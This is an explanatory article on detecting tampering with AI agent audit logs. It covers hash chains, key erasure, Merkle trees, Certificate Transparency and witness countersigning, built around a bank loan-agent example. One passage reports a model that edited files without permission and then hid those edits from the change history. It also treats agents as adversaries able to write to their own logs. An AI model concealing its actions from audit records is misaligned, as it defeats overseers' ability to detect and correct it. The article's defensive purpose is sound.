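# Detecting unauthorised access to and tampering with AI audit records

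## What is an AI audit record, and how can it be interfered with?

An AI audit record is a stored entry about one event in an AI system's operation, such as a question someone asked it, a document it fetched, a decision it made, or a person's approval of that decision. An audit log is the ordered collection of these records. When the system is an agent, meaning a language model that works through many steps and acts using software tools, the log of a single run is also called a transcript. Engineers read these logs to find faults, and auditors, regulators and courts read them to work out who did what. Several laws, including the EU's AI Act, require some operators to keep them.

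Nearly all of these readers consult the log after the event, and it is often all they have. If somebody could have changed or removed entries without leaving a trace, the log is poor evidence, however detailed it looks. The methods for detecting such tampering come mostly from computer security and financial auditing, which dealt with falsified records long before AI agents existed.

Much of the vocabulary for AI audit records comes from computer security. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. Its definition of an *audit trail* adds that the record must be sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation from beginning to result. *Terminology*, a word list from the American research organisation MITRE, treats "audit record" and "log entry" as synonyms. CSF Tools'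 *03.03.02* page reproduces a NIST requirement that each record include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome and the people or systems involved.

### One loan, six records

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide applications for personal loans. At 10:02 one morning a woman applies for £18,000. Two minutes later the agent refuses her, because it has asked a credit bureau for her file under the wrong date of birth and received the debts of a stranger with the same name. Bank policy says that a person must approve every refusal before it goes out. The loan officer gets round to it at 16:40. The run leaves six records:

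| Record | What it holds | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The application for £18,000, at 10:02 | The bank's website |
| 2. Documents retrieved | Her payslips and the bank's lending policy | The agent's harness |
| 3. Model version | The model, its instructions and its settings | The agent's harness |
| 4. Tool call | The query to the credit bureau, with the wrong date of birth, and the file that came back | The agent's harness |
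| 5. Decision | Refusal because of existing debts, sent at 10:04 | The agent's harness |
| 6. Human approval | The loan officer's click, at 16:40 | The bank's approval screen |

The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It carries out the model's tool calls and, as a rule, writes down what happened.

A version number alone would not be enough for the third record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar invented case, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that underwriters later call unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was serving that customer, which prompt templates and settings were active, who approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, in many real deployments those facts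 are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight fields for every action an agent takes. Six of them fit the loan records: the sources consulted, the version of the code, the proposed action, what actually ran, its effects and the human approval. The other two cover automatic policy checks and the handing of work from one agent to another. The eight fields exclude the model's written reasoning because it varies between models, raises privacy problems and may fall under contracts that forbid logging it. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log reasoning, including rejected plans. A reasoning trace could help in the refused applicant's case, since a mention of debts she never had would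 lead an investigator straight to the credit query. That mention would be only a lead, and the investigator would find the proof in record 4.

### From creation to reading

The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) divides the handling of log data into generation, transmission, storage, access and disposal. Different people control each stage, so it helps to follow record 4 through them.

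The harness creates the audit record, so the record's contents depend on whoever wrote the harness. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that in every one, only the harness writes the record. Under the Singapore Consensus, developers build the logging, while the organisation that deploys the agent, in this case the bank, configures it and protects the log.

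Next, the record is sent to a central log server if the bank's system administrators have set up forwarding. Until then, it is stored on the machine where the agent runs. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file with weaker protection than a traditional operating system gives its own logs, and a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite it.

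Security administrators usually run the central store. Operations staff archive old records and dispose of them once nobody needs them. Scarfone and Souppaya note that outside firms such as cloud providers may do much of this work, so people the bank doesn't know may have access to the records.

Auditors, compliance officers and incident responders then read the record, usually through a search tool. Even at this stage, entries can go unseen. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a log for a system that supervises agents and found that the software reading it silently skipped malformed lines. Unless a separate check counts the skipped lines, nobody learns that entries are missing.

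### Four kinds of interference

*Unauthorised reading* changes nothing in the log, so comparing the log with an earlier copy will not reveal it. In our example, a clerk at another branch opens record 2 to find out what the applicant, his neighbour, earns. Agent logs are tempting to such readers because they collect in one place the private documents that the agent needed for its work.

*Alteration* covers any change to what the log contains. For example, someone could correct the date of birth in record 4 so that the agent's query looks faultless. They could also insert a seventh record of a second officer's review that never took place. Reordering counts too. If someone moves record 6 ahead of record 5 and changes its time to match, the officer's late click looks like the prior approval that bank policy requires. A log keeper can also leave the original in place and show an altered copy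 to one reader, which has the same effect for that reader.

*Deletion* removes a record that once existed. Without record 4, nobody can tell why the agent classified the applicant as in debt. A deleted record may still leave traces, such as a gap in the numbering or a copy in a backup.

*Omission* means that the record was never created. For example, the agent queried the bureau, but the harness did not log the query. The numbering has no gap, because the missing record never had a number, and no backup contains it. Dai and colleagues also use "omission" for deleted material, but it helps to distinguish the two because they need different detection methods.

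Omission is also accidental more often than the other kinds of interference are. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, and kept a second log outside it. In 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, SWE-agent's records lacked tool calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected those calls, for instance because the model sent several at once, and had recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Of the 365 unaltered records that the team compared with the outside log, 33 would have misled a reader. Nearly all of those came from SWE-agent, so most harnesses did much better. Jing found that records can also be lost when several programs write to the same log at once. With two programs, 9.66% of the records vanished, and with eight, 31.32% did. Locking the file prevented the loss but made each write take about four and a half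 times as long. These are one researcher's measurements on one machine, and other systems will have different numbers. Large vendors' products can have gaps too, and Microsoft had to close one in the logging of its Copilot assistant in 2025.

### Who might interfere

An outsider must first gain access, through a stolen password or a flaw in the software. They can then do whatever the compromised account or machine can do. If they control the machine that runs the harness, they control what the harness writes from then on. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their own recorder can protect the history from before the break-in but cannot guarantee that later entries are true.

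Employees have legitimate but narrow access. The loan officer can read the applications assigned to her and can create record 6 by clicking, but she normally cannot edit the log. Her easiest abuse is to look things up out of curiosity, as with the clerk above. She can also make record 6 worthless without altering it, by approving refusals she has not read. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a logged confirmation shows only an event attributed to somebody's account, not what that person understood.

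Administrators pose a more serious risk. According to Scarfone and Souppaya, system administrators typically configure logging, control where the records go, maintain the logging software and provide copies on request. Someone with all these powers could commit all four kinds of interference and turn off the logging that might have revealed it. The standard remedy is separation of duties, which divides powers so that no single party can both take an action and alter the record of it.

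That remedy is weaker when the operating company itself tampers with the records. The bank employs the administrators, decides how long to keep the records and may well hold the only copy. It also has a motive, since the refused applicant might sue. Zhao and colleagues' main example has three logs from separately run systems, which protects well against a rogue agent or the team that runs it. But all three belong to the same firm, and its management could presumably order them changed.

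The AI system itself is the newest potential source of interference. Its access depends on its tools and permissions, and an agent that can write files on the machine where its log is stored may be able to write to the log. Jing treats the agent as the adversary and keeps the log outside the area where the agent can write. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card* of April 2026 provides some evidence of the risk. It reports that the model, having edited files without permission, took further steps to keep those edits out of the change history. The newsletter kenhuangus reports that such cover-ups occurred in below 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, and only in early versions of the model. At that rate, a cover-up is unlikely on any single loan, but a system that handles millions of requests could still produce some.

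### Hashes, keys and append-only storage

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a public procedure computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing one digit of the date of birth in record 4 gives a different one. If the procedure is sound, nobody can in practice alter the record and keep the old hash. But someone who alters the record can compute a new hash for it, so the original hash has to be stored where that person cannot change it.

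A *message authentication code* is a tag that the writer computes from the record and a secret key. An intruder without the key cannot make a valid tag for a forged record. The writer and the checker share the key, so either of them could have produced any given tag. That may be acceptable between two departments of the bank, but the tag is little use to an applicant who suspects the bank.

*Digital signatures* avoid this problem by using a pair of keys. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature on record 4 shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those data, but the data could still be false.

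*Append-only storage* allows new records to be added but prevents changes to old ones. Linux can mark a file as append-only, but an administrator with full privileges can remove the mark. Write-once storage is stricter and keeps each record unchanged until a set date. In some products, even an administrator cannot change the record before then.

Storage of this sort is tamper-resistant, which means it makes records hard to change. Hashes, codes and signatures are tamper-evident: they let a checker see that a change took place, but don't prevent it. Similarly, the button on a jam jar lid pops up when someone opens the jar, but it doesn't stop them from opening it, and it protects only customers who look at it. Neither property prevents or reveals snooping like the nosy clerk's, because reading a record doesn't change it.

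### Was it changed, and was it ever complete?

A reader of any log needs to know, among other things, whether anybody has changed it since its records were written, and good tools exist for checking this. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited, deleted and reordered records in test logs, and their full system detected every attempt without a false alarm.

A log can also be incomplete or false when it is first written. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not aim for completeness, because their recorder can provide evidence only of events that reach it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain (a log in which each record carries the hash of the one before) to aider, another programming harness, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 more it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because nobody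 had changed the log after it was written.

Zhao and colleagues explain why with a short proof. The same log can result from two histories, one in which the agent did only what the log contains and one in which it also did something forbidden that the log's writer left out. No rule for judging that log alone can tell the two histories apart. Signatures do not help, because they are also the same in both. A record by another writer does help. In a teaching example they give, a firm's signed agent log passes verification and contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway has delivered four. Even then the auditor cannot yet blame the agent, because the log may have dropped an entry or a person may have used the same account.

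In the loan case, the credit bureau also records the bank's queries, because it bills the bank for them. If the bill lists a query at 10:03 and the bank's log has none, something is missing from the log, even if all its signatures are valid.

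## How does cryptography show that a record was changed or removed?

A hash stored out of an intruder's reach protects one record, so a log of a million records would need a million safely stored hashes. Linking the hashes together reduces the number that need safe storage to one. Most designs for tamper-evident logs start with linked hashes and add protection for cases where the linking fails or takes too long to check.

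### Chaining the six records

In a *hash chain*, the log software computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new record together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash procedure, and || means writing one piece of data directly after the other. No hash exists before the first record, so the software starts from a fixed value such as a row of zeros.

For the loan, the software computes h₁ from the zeros and the application. It then computes h₂ from h₁ and the retrieved documents, and continues this way up to h₆, which it computes from h₅ and the loan officer's approval. Each hash depends on the one before it, so h₆ depends on every character of all six records. The latest hash, here h₆, is called the *log head*.

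Suppose that an engineer gave the agent new instructions that morning without the required review. When the applicant complains, he edits record 3 so that it names the old, approved instructions. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the beginning. The hashes in this table are invented, and real ones are much longer:

| Record | Hash in the log | Hash the auditor computes | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
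| 1. Request | 7c1e | 7c1e | Yes |
| 2. Documents retrieved | b094 | b094 | Yes |
| 3. Model version (edited) | 2fd8 | e613 | No |
| 4. Tool call | 915a | 0cb7 | No |
| 5. Decision | d3e0 | 58f2 | No |
| 6. Human approval | 46ab | a97d | No |

Nobody changed records 4 to 6, but their hashes fail too, because each calculation starts from the wrong result for the previous record. If the auditor instead starts each calculation from the previous record's hash in the log, only record 3 fails, so she knows where to look.

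The same check detects deletion. If record 4 were missing, the auditor would combine h₃ with the decision, and the result would not match the hash stored with the decision. Inserting a record or swapping two would also cause a mismatch.

The same record must always produce exactly the same data, or a harmless rewrite of the file could look like tampering. This can happen with JSON, a text format common in software logs, because a program can list the same fields in a different order or write the same number in different ways. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this in their recorder for AI agents by using a binary format with fixed rules for field order and how numbers are written.

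### When the intruder rebuilds the chain

The hash procedure is public and the engineer in this example has all the records, so he could have hidden his edit by computing new hashes for records 3 to 6 and replacing the old ones, which takes a computer almost no time. The edited log would then pass every internal check, and an auditor who had only the log could not tell that it had been changed.

She could detect the change if she had kept an old log head where the engineer couldn't reach it. If she noted 46ab on the evening of the application, she would see that it doesn't match the rebuilt chain's head, a97d, and know that something had changed. To fool her, the engineer would need an altered log that still produced 46ab. Nobody knows how to find such a log when the hash is a real one of full length.

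If the bank sends its log head to the auditor at noon each day, that day's head is h₅, because the loan officer doesn't approve the loan until 16:40. The auditor can then detect any later change to the first five records. The approval has no outside protection until noon the next day, and this delay is its *exposure window*. Sending heads more often shortens the window, provided that the recipient is independent of anyone who might alter the log.

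### Erasing old keys

A machine without a reliable connection may go hours between sending log heads, and the records it makes in the meantime need their own protection. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a goal for this situation called *forward integrity*, which is that an intruder who takes over the machine cannot forge records it made earlier. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit them with the first definition of this property for audit logs.

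Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a full logging system with this property, which they had presented a year earlier in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. It combines a hash chain with message authentication codes, the tags that only someone with the secret key can make. Leaving out some details, it works like this:

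1. Before the log opens, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, k₁.
2. The logging machine writes record 1, computes h₁, and uses k₁ to make a tag for h₁.
3. It computes the next key, k₂ = H(k₁), and erases k₁.
4. It does the same for record 2 with k₂, and so on. The general rule is kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ).

The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. An intruder on the logging machine finds only the current key and can't feasibly recover earlier ones, because that would require reversing the hash.

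Suppose an attacker takes over the machine at noon, when the log holds five records and the machine holds k₆, the tag key for record 6. He cannot make a valid tag for an altered version of records 1 to 5, or for a new record inserted among them. He also can't read those records, because the system encrypts each one with a key that it derives from that record's tag key and then destroys. But he can write anything he likes with a valid tag from record 6 onwards, including an approval at 12:05 that the loan officer never gave. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect records written after a takeover.

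An intruder who gains access after a record is written but before its key is erased can forge that record as well. According to *Faster Yet Safer*, the delay before a record is protected on a busy system can be long enough for an intruder to alter the record of the break-in. The scheme also depends on erasing every copy of a key. If a backup captured k₁, anyone who found it could compute all the later keys and forge the entire log.

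Schneier and Kelsey let the system's designer decide how often the logging machine contacts the trusted machine. If a takeover is likely every minute, the logging machine should send its records at least that often, so it must be online nearly all the time. A machine that intruders rarely reach can report much less often.

Ma and Tsudik found that an auditor who checks only the latest tag in such a log can miss an earlier change. Schneier and Kelsey argue that one valid tag authenticates every earlier record, because the tag covers the chain hash, which depends on all the records before it. But suppose the noon intruder edits record 3 and recomputes h₃, h₄ and h₅. He can't make new tags for these hashes, so he leaves the old tags, which no longer match. At 16:40 the machine adds record 6 and tags the new h₆ with k₆, and that tag is valid. If the auditor sends only the latest hash and tag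 to the trusted machine, it will confirm them.

Checking every tag would reveal the tampering, because the tags on records 3 to 5 would fail. Ma and Tsudik note that Schneier and Kelsey never mention this step. Until the trusted machine receives all the records and does the full check, the auditor may be working from a falsified log, a problem Ma and Tsudik call *delayed detection*. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) offers a way to avoid this delay by using digital signatures, which an auditor can check without the trusted machine.

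### Cutting off the end

Now suppose the intruder breaks in at 10:05 and deletes records 4 and 5. The three remaining records have correct hashes and valid tags, so the log looks just as it did at 10:03, before the agent queried the credit bureau. This attack is called *truncation*, and it is an obvious one to try because the newest records are the most likely to contain signs of the break-in.

How serious this is depends on what information the trusted machine has. Schneier and Kelsey expect it to detect the missing records the next time the two machines communicate, because the intruder can't make valid replacements. Ma and Tsudik reply that it will not detect the loss unless it has the expected number of records to compare against. Most logs record events as they happen, at irregular times, so a short log may just mean that few events occurred.

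The objection holds for logs that are still open. For finished logs, Schneier and Kelsey answer it with a *closing record*. When the run ends, the machine writes a final entry to say so and erases its last key. An intruder who cut the log after record 3 would need k₄ to write a closing record as number 4, and he doesn't have it. A log with no closing record is therefore suspect, although a crash would also leave a log without one. If an agent's run takes five minutes and has its own log, that log is vulnerable to truncation for only those five minutes, whereas the loan's log stays open until the officer gives her approval.

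An open log needs a *signed count*. At intervals, the machine signs a statement such as "five records, log head d3e0" and sends it elsewhere. Anyone who later receives a log of three records can compare it with the statement and see that two are missing. The statement can't show whether records made after it were removed.

Ma and Tsudik propose a different defence, in which the machine doesn't need to send anything out until somebody checks the log. The machine combines each new tag with the earlier ones into a single running tag and erases the separate tags. The intruder then finds one tag that covers all five records. To pass off the first three as the complete log, he needs the running tag from just after record 3, which no longer exists unless a backup saved a copy.

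The drawback is that when a check fails, the auditor knows only that something in the log is wrong, not which record. She also has to verify every record to verify one. Keeping the separate tags as well would solve this, but the method of combining them is public, so an intruder could combine the tags of records 1 to 3 into a valid running tag for a shorter log. Ma and Tsudik point to an extended version of their scheme that prevents this.

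Newer systems still involve a trade-off between precision and speed. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) compare two that protect operating-system logs. KennyLoggings makes a tag for every record. QuickLog2 merges all the tags into one, which makes verification more efficient but tampering harder to pinpoint.

### Proofs from a tree

Adding a record to a hash chain takes little computation, but checking that a record belongs to the chain can require a lot of data. Suppose the refused applicant's lawyer holds a log head from the bank and wants proof that record 3 is part of that log. The bank must give him material on every later record, including those about other customers, so that he can recompute the chain up to the head. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculate that in a log of 80 million records such a proof would take 40 million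 hashes on average, or about 800 MB.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof far smaller. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains at the top. That hash is the log head. Here is the tree for eight records, the six from the loan and two from the next customer's application:

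```
                    log head
                /              \
           h(1-4)              h(5-8)
          /      \            /      \
      h(1-2)    h(3-4)    h(5-6)    h(7-8)
       /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
      1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
```

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the bank gives the lawyer the record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, h(1-2) and h(5-8). He hashes record 3 himself and combines the result with the hash of record 4 to get h(3-4). Combining that with h(1-2) gives h(1-4), and combining that with h(5-8) gives a log head. If this matches the head he already holds, record 3 is in the log exactly as he sees it. This is called an *inclusion proof*. He sees only hashes of the other customers' records.

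Doubling the number of records in the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. The proof contains 3 hashes for a log of eight records, 20 for about a million, and 30 for about a billion. Hashes are commonly 32 bytes long, so the proof for a log of a million records takes up 640 bytes.

An ordinary Merkle tree suits data that someone trustworthy has compiled once and signed. A log keeps growing, so its head changes with every record. Its keeper may also be dishonest from the start, which Schneier and Kelsey's scheme doesn't allow for. The noon head and the evening head could each belong to a valid tree, yet the two trees could contain different versions of record 3.

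Crosby and Wallach designed their *history tree* to rule this out. It treats places that have no record yet as empty, so anyone can reconstruct an old head by leaving out the later records. In the loan example, the auditor has the noon head, which covers five records, and the evening head, which covers six. The bank gives her three hashes: h(1-4), the hash of record 5 and the hash of record 6. She computes the noon head from the first two, treating every later place as empty. Then she adds the hash of record 6 and computes the evening head.

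If both results match the heads she holds, the evening log is the noon log plus one record. If the bank had altered record 3 in between, the two heads would require different values of h(1-4), and the bank can give her only one. This is a *consistency proof*, and it takes at most two hashes for each level of the tree, or 40 for a log of about a million records. The auditor doesn't need to see records 1 to 4.

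Somebody has to ask for these proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log keeper who knows that nobody will check a particular head can tamper freely with the records that depend on it. Random checks can be enough to catch repeated tampering. If an auditor checks one head in a hundred, and each act of tampering shows in just one head, a single act will escape detection 99% of the time, but the chance that 500 such acts will all escape is below 1%.

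The tree can also make legitimate deletion verifiable. Retention rules often require the bank to delete old records, and an ordinary chain can't show whether a deletion followed those rules or destroyed evidence. In Crosby and Wallach's method, whoever submits a record can mark it, for instance as a refusal that the bank must keep. The software also marks every branch above that record and includes the marks in the data it hashes. The bank can then delete an unmarked branch, keep only the hash at its top, and prove that the branch contained no marked records. Crosby and Wallach tested this on a log of 4 million records by deleting everything except the entries from one computer. This removed 98.08% of the records and left a tree 2.29% of the original size. The method relies on submitters marking records honestly when they add them.

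### How fast it is

Crosby and Wallach built a prototype and filled it with 80 million entries, by replaying a log of 4 million from their department's servers twenty times. They ran it on one core of a 2.4 GHz desktop processor:

| Task | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Add a record and sign the new log head | 1,750 |
| Add a record and compute the new head without signing it | 10,500 |
| Make a consistency proof | 10,500 to 18,000 |
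| Make an inclusion proof for one of the latest 5 million records | 8,600 |
| Make an inclusion proof for a record anywhere in the log | 32 |

Signing took 83% of the time needed to add a record, so a busy log can save a lot of time by signing one head for a whole batch. Signing one head in every sixteen would raise the rate to an estimated 17,000 records a second. The figure of 32 is due to the slow disk, because the full log didn't fit in the machine's memory. Inclusion proofs for records anywhere in the log averaged 3,100 bytes, more than the bare hashes would need, partly because each hash came with 20 bytes of search information. The tree took up 13.6 GB, almost doubling the space the log needed.

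These measurements are from 2009, and performance was already more than adequate for the department's servers, which produced only about ten entries a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median delay of about 48 millionths of a second for each recorded action, mostly on artificial workloads, plus 512 bytes of storage. That delay is negligible for an AI agent that waits a second or more for each answer from its model. Their recorder links individual records in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree over each batch, and hashes the top of each tree together with the result for the previous batch. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the hash for the next one no longer matches what comes before it.

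### Finding the altered records

When a log fails a check against an old head, the investigator learns only that somebody changed something before the check. *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering*, by Pavlou and Snodgrass, database researchers at the University of Arizona, describes how to narrow this down. Their method starts with a database that keeps every old version of its data, so no entry should ever change. At regular intervals, the database sends a hash of everything so far to an outside notarisation service. A separate program, the validator, periodically hashes the whole database again and checks with the service whether the result matches.

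Their worked example covers 24 days, with a notarised hash every two days and a validation every six. Suppose the loan applicant was refused on day 16 and the engineer edited record 3 on day 22. The validation on day 18 succeeds and the one on day 24 fails, so the edit must have been made between those two days.

To find out which record he edited, the investigator hashes the database again from the beginning and compares her result with the notarised hash at each two-day mark. The hashes match up to day 14 but differ from day 16 onwards, so the altered record must date from day 15 or 16. She now has two days of records to go through instead of 24, and if the bank has a backup, she can compare them with it line by line.

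She can place the record only within the interval between notarised hashes, and the edit only within the interval between validations. With hourly notarisation and daily validation, the bank could narrow the search to one hour's records and the edit to a single day. Validation takes the most work because the program has to read every old record, any of which might have changed. Pavlou and Snodgrass recommend running it immediately after a notarisation, because it can check only data that the service has already notarised.

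This simple method has two weaknesses. Each notarised hash covers everything from the first day, so once one fails, all the later ones fail too. If the engineer had also edited a record from day 20, the investigator would see no sign of it. She can also be misled if he changes the date on a record. Moving a record from day 10 to day 14 produces its first mismatch at the day-10 mark, and so does moving one from day 14 to day 10. Day 10 is the record's true date in the first case and its false date in the second, and she can't tell from the hashes alone which case she is looking at.

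Pavlou and Snodgrass therefore add more chains, each covering only part of the database, so that a failure in one part doesn't hide the state of the rest. The extra chains require more hashing, and their results can be ambiguous. In an online appendix, they show how one of their methods, RGBY, can produce false positives. Another method gives the investigator a *candidate set*, which *The Tiled Bitmap Forensic Analysis Algorithm* (Pavlou and Snodgrass, 2010) defines as all the possible locations of the tampering. Some of the records in the set may be untouched, so the investigator should treat it as a list of places to look.

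None of these methods shows who tampered with a record, or even whether anyone did. A failing disk or a software bug can also corrupt a record, and the hash check will fail in the same way.

### Records that were false from the start

Chains, tags and trees all compare a log with its own past, so they can't reveal an error that was there from the beginning, like the false records that Dai and colleagues made aider write. In a 2006 email reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey warned that his own method is no use if the machine writes false records in the first place. Crosby and Wallach likewise concede that a malicious program could submit garbage to their log, which would preserve it unchanged.

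Preserving a false record still has some value. Suppose the harness sent the credit bureau the wrong date of birth but wrote the right one in record 4. If someone later finds the wrong date in the bureau's own log, the bank cannot change record 4 to match without breaking the chain, so it has to explain why the two differ.

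## What if the organisation that keeps the log is the one that alters it?

Suppose the bank's management, rather than a lone engineer, wants the loan log changed. Three weeks after the refusal, the applicant's lawyer writes in. The bank edits record 3 to name the approved instructions, recomputes every later hash and signs the new log head with its own key. The signature is valid, but it shows only who signed the head, and the bank can sign as many heads as it likes.

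If a regulator kept an older head, the bank cannot produce a consistency proof from that head to the rewritten log. But the bank can keep two logs and show the real one to the regulator and the edited one to the lawyer. In this *split view*, each log grows normally and passes every check its reader makes. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that a reader who deals only with the log keeper can never rule out a split view.

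The regulator and the lawyer can expose the bank by comparing the signed heads it gave them. If the heads cover the same number of records but their hashes differ, the two readers hold contradictory statements, both signed by the bank. The bank could then only claim that somebody stole its key. The main difficulty is getting readers to compare heads when they may not know of each other.

### DigiNotar and the public certificate logs

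The longest-running attempt to solve this problem concerns website certificates. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which are signed statements that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. Browsers trust many authorities, and before 2013 any of them could issue a certificate for any site without the owner finding out.

In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July he issued his first false certificate. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, later identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. Somebody used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the damage, but the Google certificate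 appeared in public on 28 August.

DigiNotar's own records could not show how much damage the intruder had done. The company stored most of its logs on servers he controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering in those logs. They could draw tentative conclusions from suspicious entries but none from the absence of such entries. Since nobody could say which certificates were genuine, the rules required every certificate from the affected authorities to be revoked. DigiNotar was a victim, but outsiders had no better evidence than if its management had falsified the logs.

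Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, was a response to this and similar attacks. Google launched the first log in March 2013, and Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, published the standard that June. It is also known as RFC 6962, and it divides the work among three roles:

- The *log* accepts certificates from anyone and returns a signed receipt for each, promising to include it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. It regularly signs a new head.
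- A *monitor* downloads every entry, rebuilds the tree and checks that the result matches the signed head. It also looks for certificates that should not exist. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ* gives the example of MIT watching for every certificate issued under its own domain name.
- An *auditor* holds only fragments, such as one receipt or two heads, and asks the log for inclusion and consistency proofs to check that they fit together.

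*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162; Laurie, 2021) revises the standard. It keeps both kinds of proof and adds a procedure for shutting down a log, but the industry has mostly stayed with the 2013 version.

Browser makers enforce the logging of certificates. According to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, Chrome requires logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, and Apple for those issued after 15 October 2018. A certificate authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but these browsers will reject it. A bank could apply a similar rule by having its mail system refuse to send any loan decision that lacks a log receipt.

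In 2017 the logs exposed serious misconduct by Symantec, then one of the large certificate authorities. It had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and the major platforms eventually stopped trusting it.

### When the logs themselves failed

Log operators have also caused failures, though none is known to have done so on purpose. In 2016 Izenpe, a Spanish authority that ran a log, used the log's signing key for a test system as well. This accidentally produced a split view, and Izenpe lost its place as a log operator.

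In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. Four of the fatal ones involved inconsistent signed heads. Most of the causes he lists are mundane, such as software that issued receipts faster than it could add the certificates, unsuitable databases, and a test log connected to live data. He attributes one failure to a security compromise and none to a dishonest operator, although four causes remain unknown.

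The checks can detect a change to a single bit. On 30 June 2021 Ayer's monitor computed a head from the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022, and the result did not match the signed head. He traced the mismatch to one flipped bit in the hash of one entry, probably caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) explains that the operator, DigiCert, could not repair the error because it had already signed a head that depended on the wrong hash and could not find a certificate that would produce that hash. O'Brien (2021) announced the log's retirement in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*.

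Websites came to no harm, because browsers require receipts from several logs. For the same reason, when DigiCert (2020) had to freeze another log, CT2, after a security incident in May 2020, it could tell customers that their existing certificates should keep working. More recently, in September 2025, IPng retired one of its logs about two weeks after launch because a software bug had put incorrect data into two entries.

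A bank is worse placed than these operators because it has only one log of its loan decisions and can't retire it and switch to another. If a bit flips in that log, the bank will blame the hardware, but a bank that had tampered with the log would give the same explanation. A copy of the records held by somebody else would usually show whether the explanation was true.

This history is also less reassuring than it looks, because Ayer can count only the failures that somebody noticed. Accidents are easy to notice because the operator isn't hiding them. An operator who deliberately creates a split view might show the false version of the log to a single victim and a valid one to every monitor.

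### Why gossip was not enough

Laurie and colleagues expected readers to detect split views through *gossip*, or exchanging the signed heads they have seen. They wrote that all clients should do this but left the mechanism to a later document.

That document never became a standard. Two years later, *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) said that a way to check whether a log's operator is honest was still missing, and gave privacy, efficiency and ease of deployment as the obstacles. Privacy is an obstacle because a browser that reports which certificates it has received also reveals which sites its user visits. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft that expired in July 2018, proposed that browsers could return receipts to the websites, pass heads around through those websites, or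 send what they had seen to a trusted auditor.

Meiklejohn and colleagues quote a finding of "next to no deployment in the wild" for any gossip method. They attribute this to the proposals' requirements, such as changes to internet infrastructure, communication among large numbers of participants, or a blockchain. Gossip would be even harder for loan applicants, who don't know one another and have no software running on their behalf.

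### Witnesses

A *witness* is an independent party that checks and countersigns log heads, so that readers don't have to find each other. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* specifies the exchange:

1. The log keeper sends the witness a new signed head, with a consistency proof from the last head that this witness countersigned.
2. The witness checks the keeper's signature, and checks that the proof starts from the head it has on file.
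3. If the proof is valid, the witness saves the new head and only then returns a dated countersignature.
4. If the proof fails, the witness refuses to sign. It may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.

The witness needs to store only the latest head for each log, so its work takes few resources. It never sees the records. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that witnesses make sure everyone sees the same list, while monitors or auditors judge whether the entries on it are legitimate.

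A countersignature from one witness is not enough to rule out a split view. A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list, where the developers of a log for software signatures discuss its design, explained in 2022 that a countersignature shows only that the keeper presented no split view to that witness. The bank could keep the second log hidden from that witness. Readers therefore insist on countersignatures from several witnesses, and they can work out how many they need with a short calculation.

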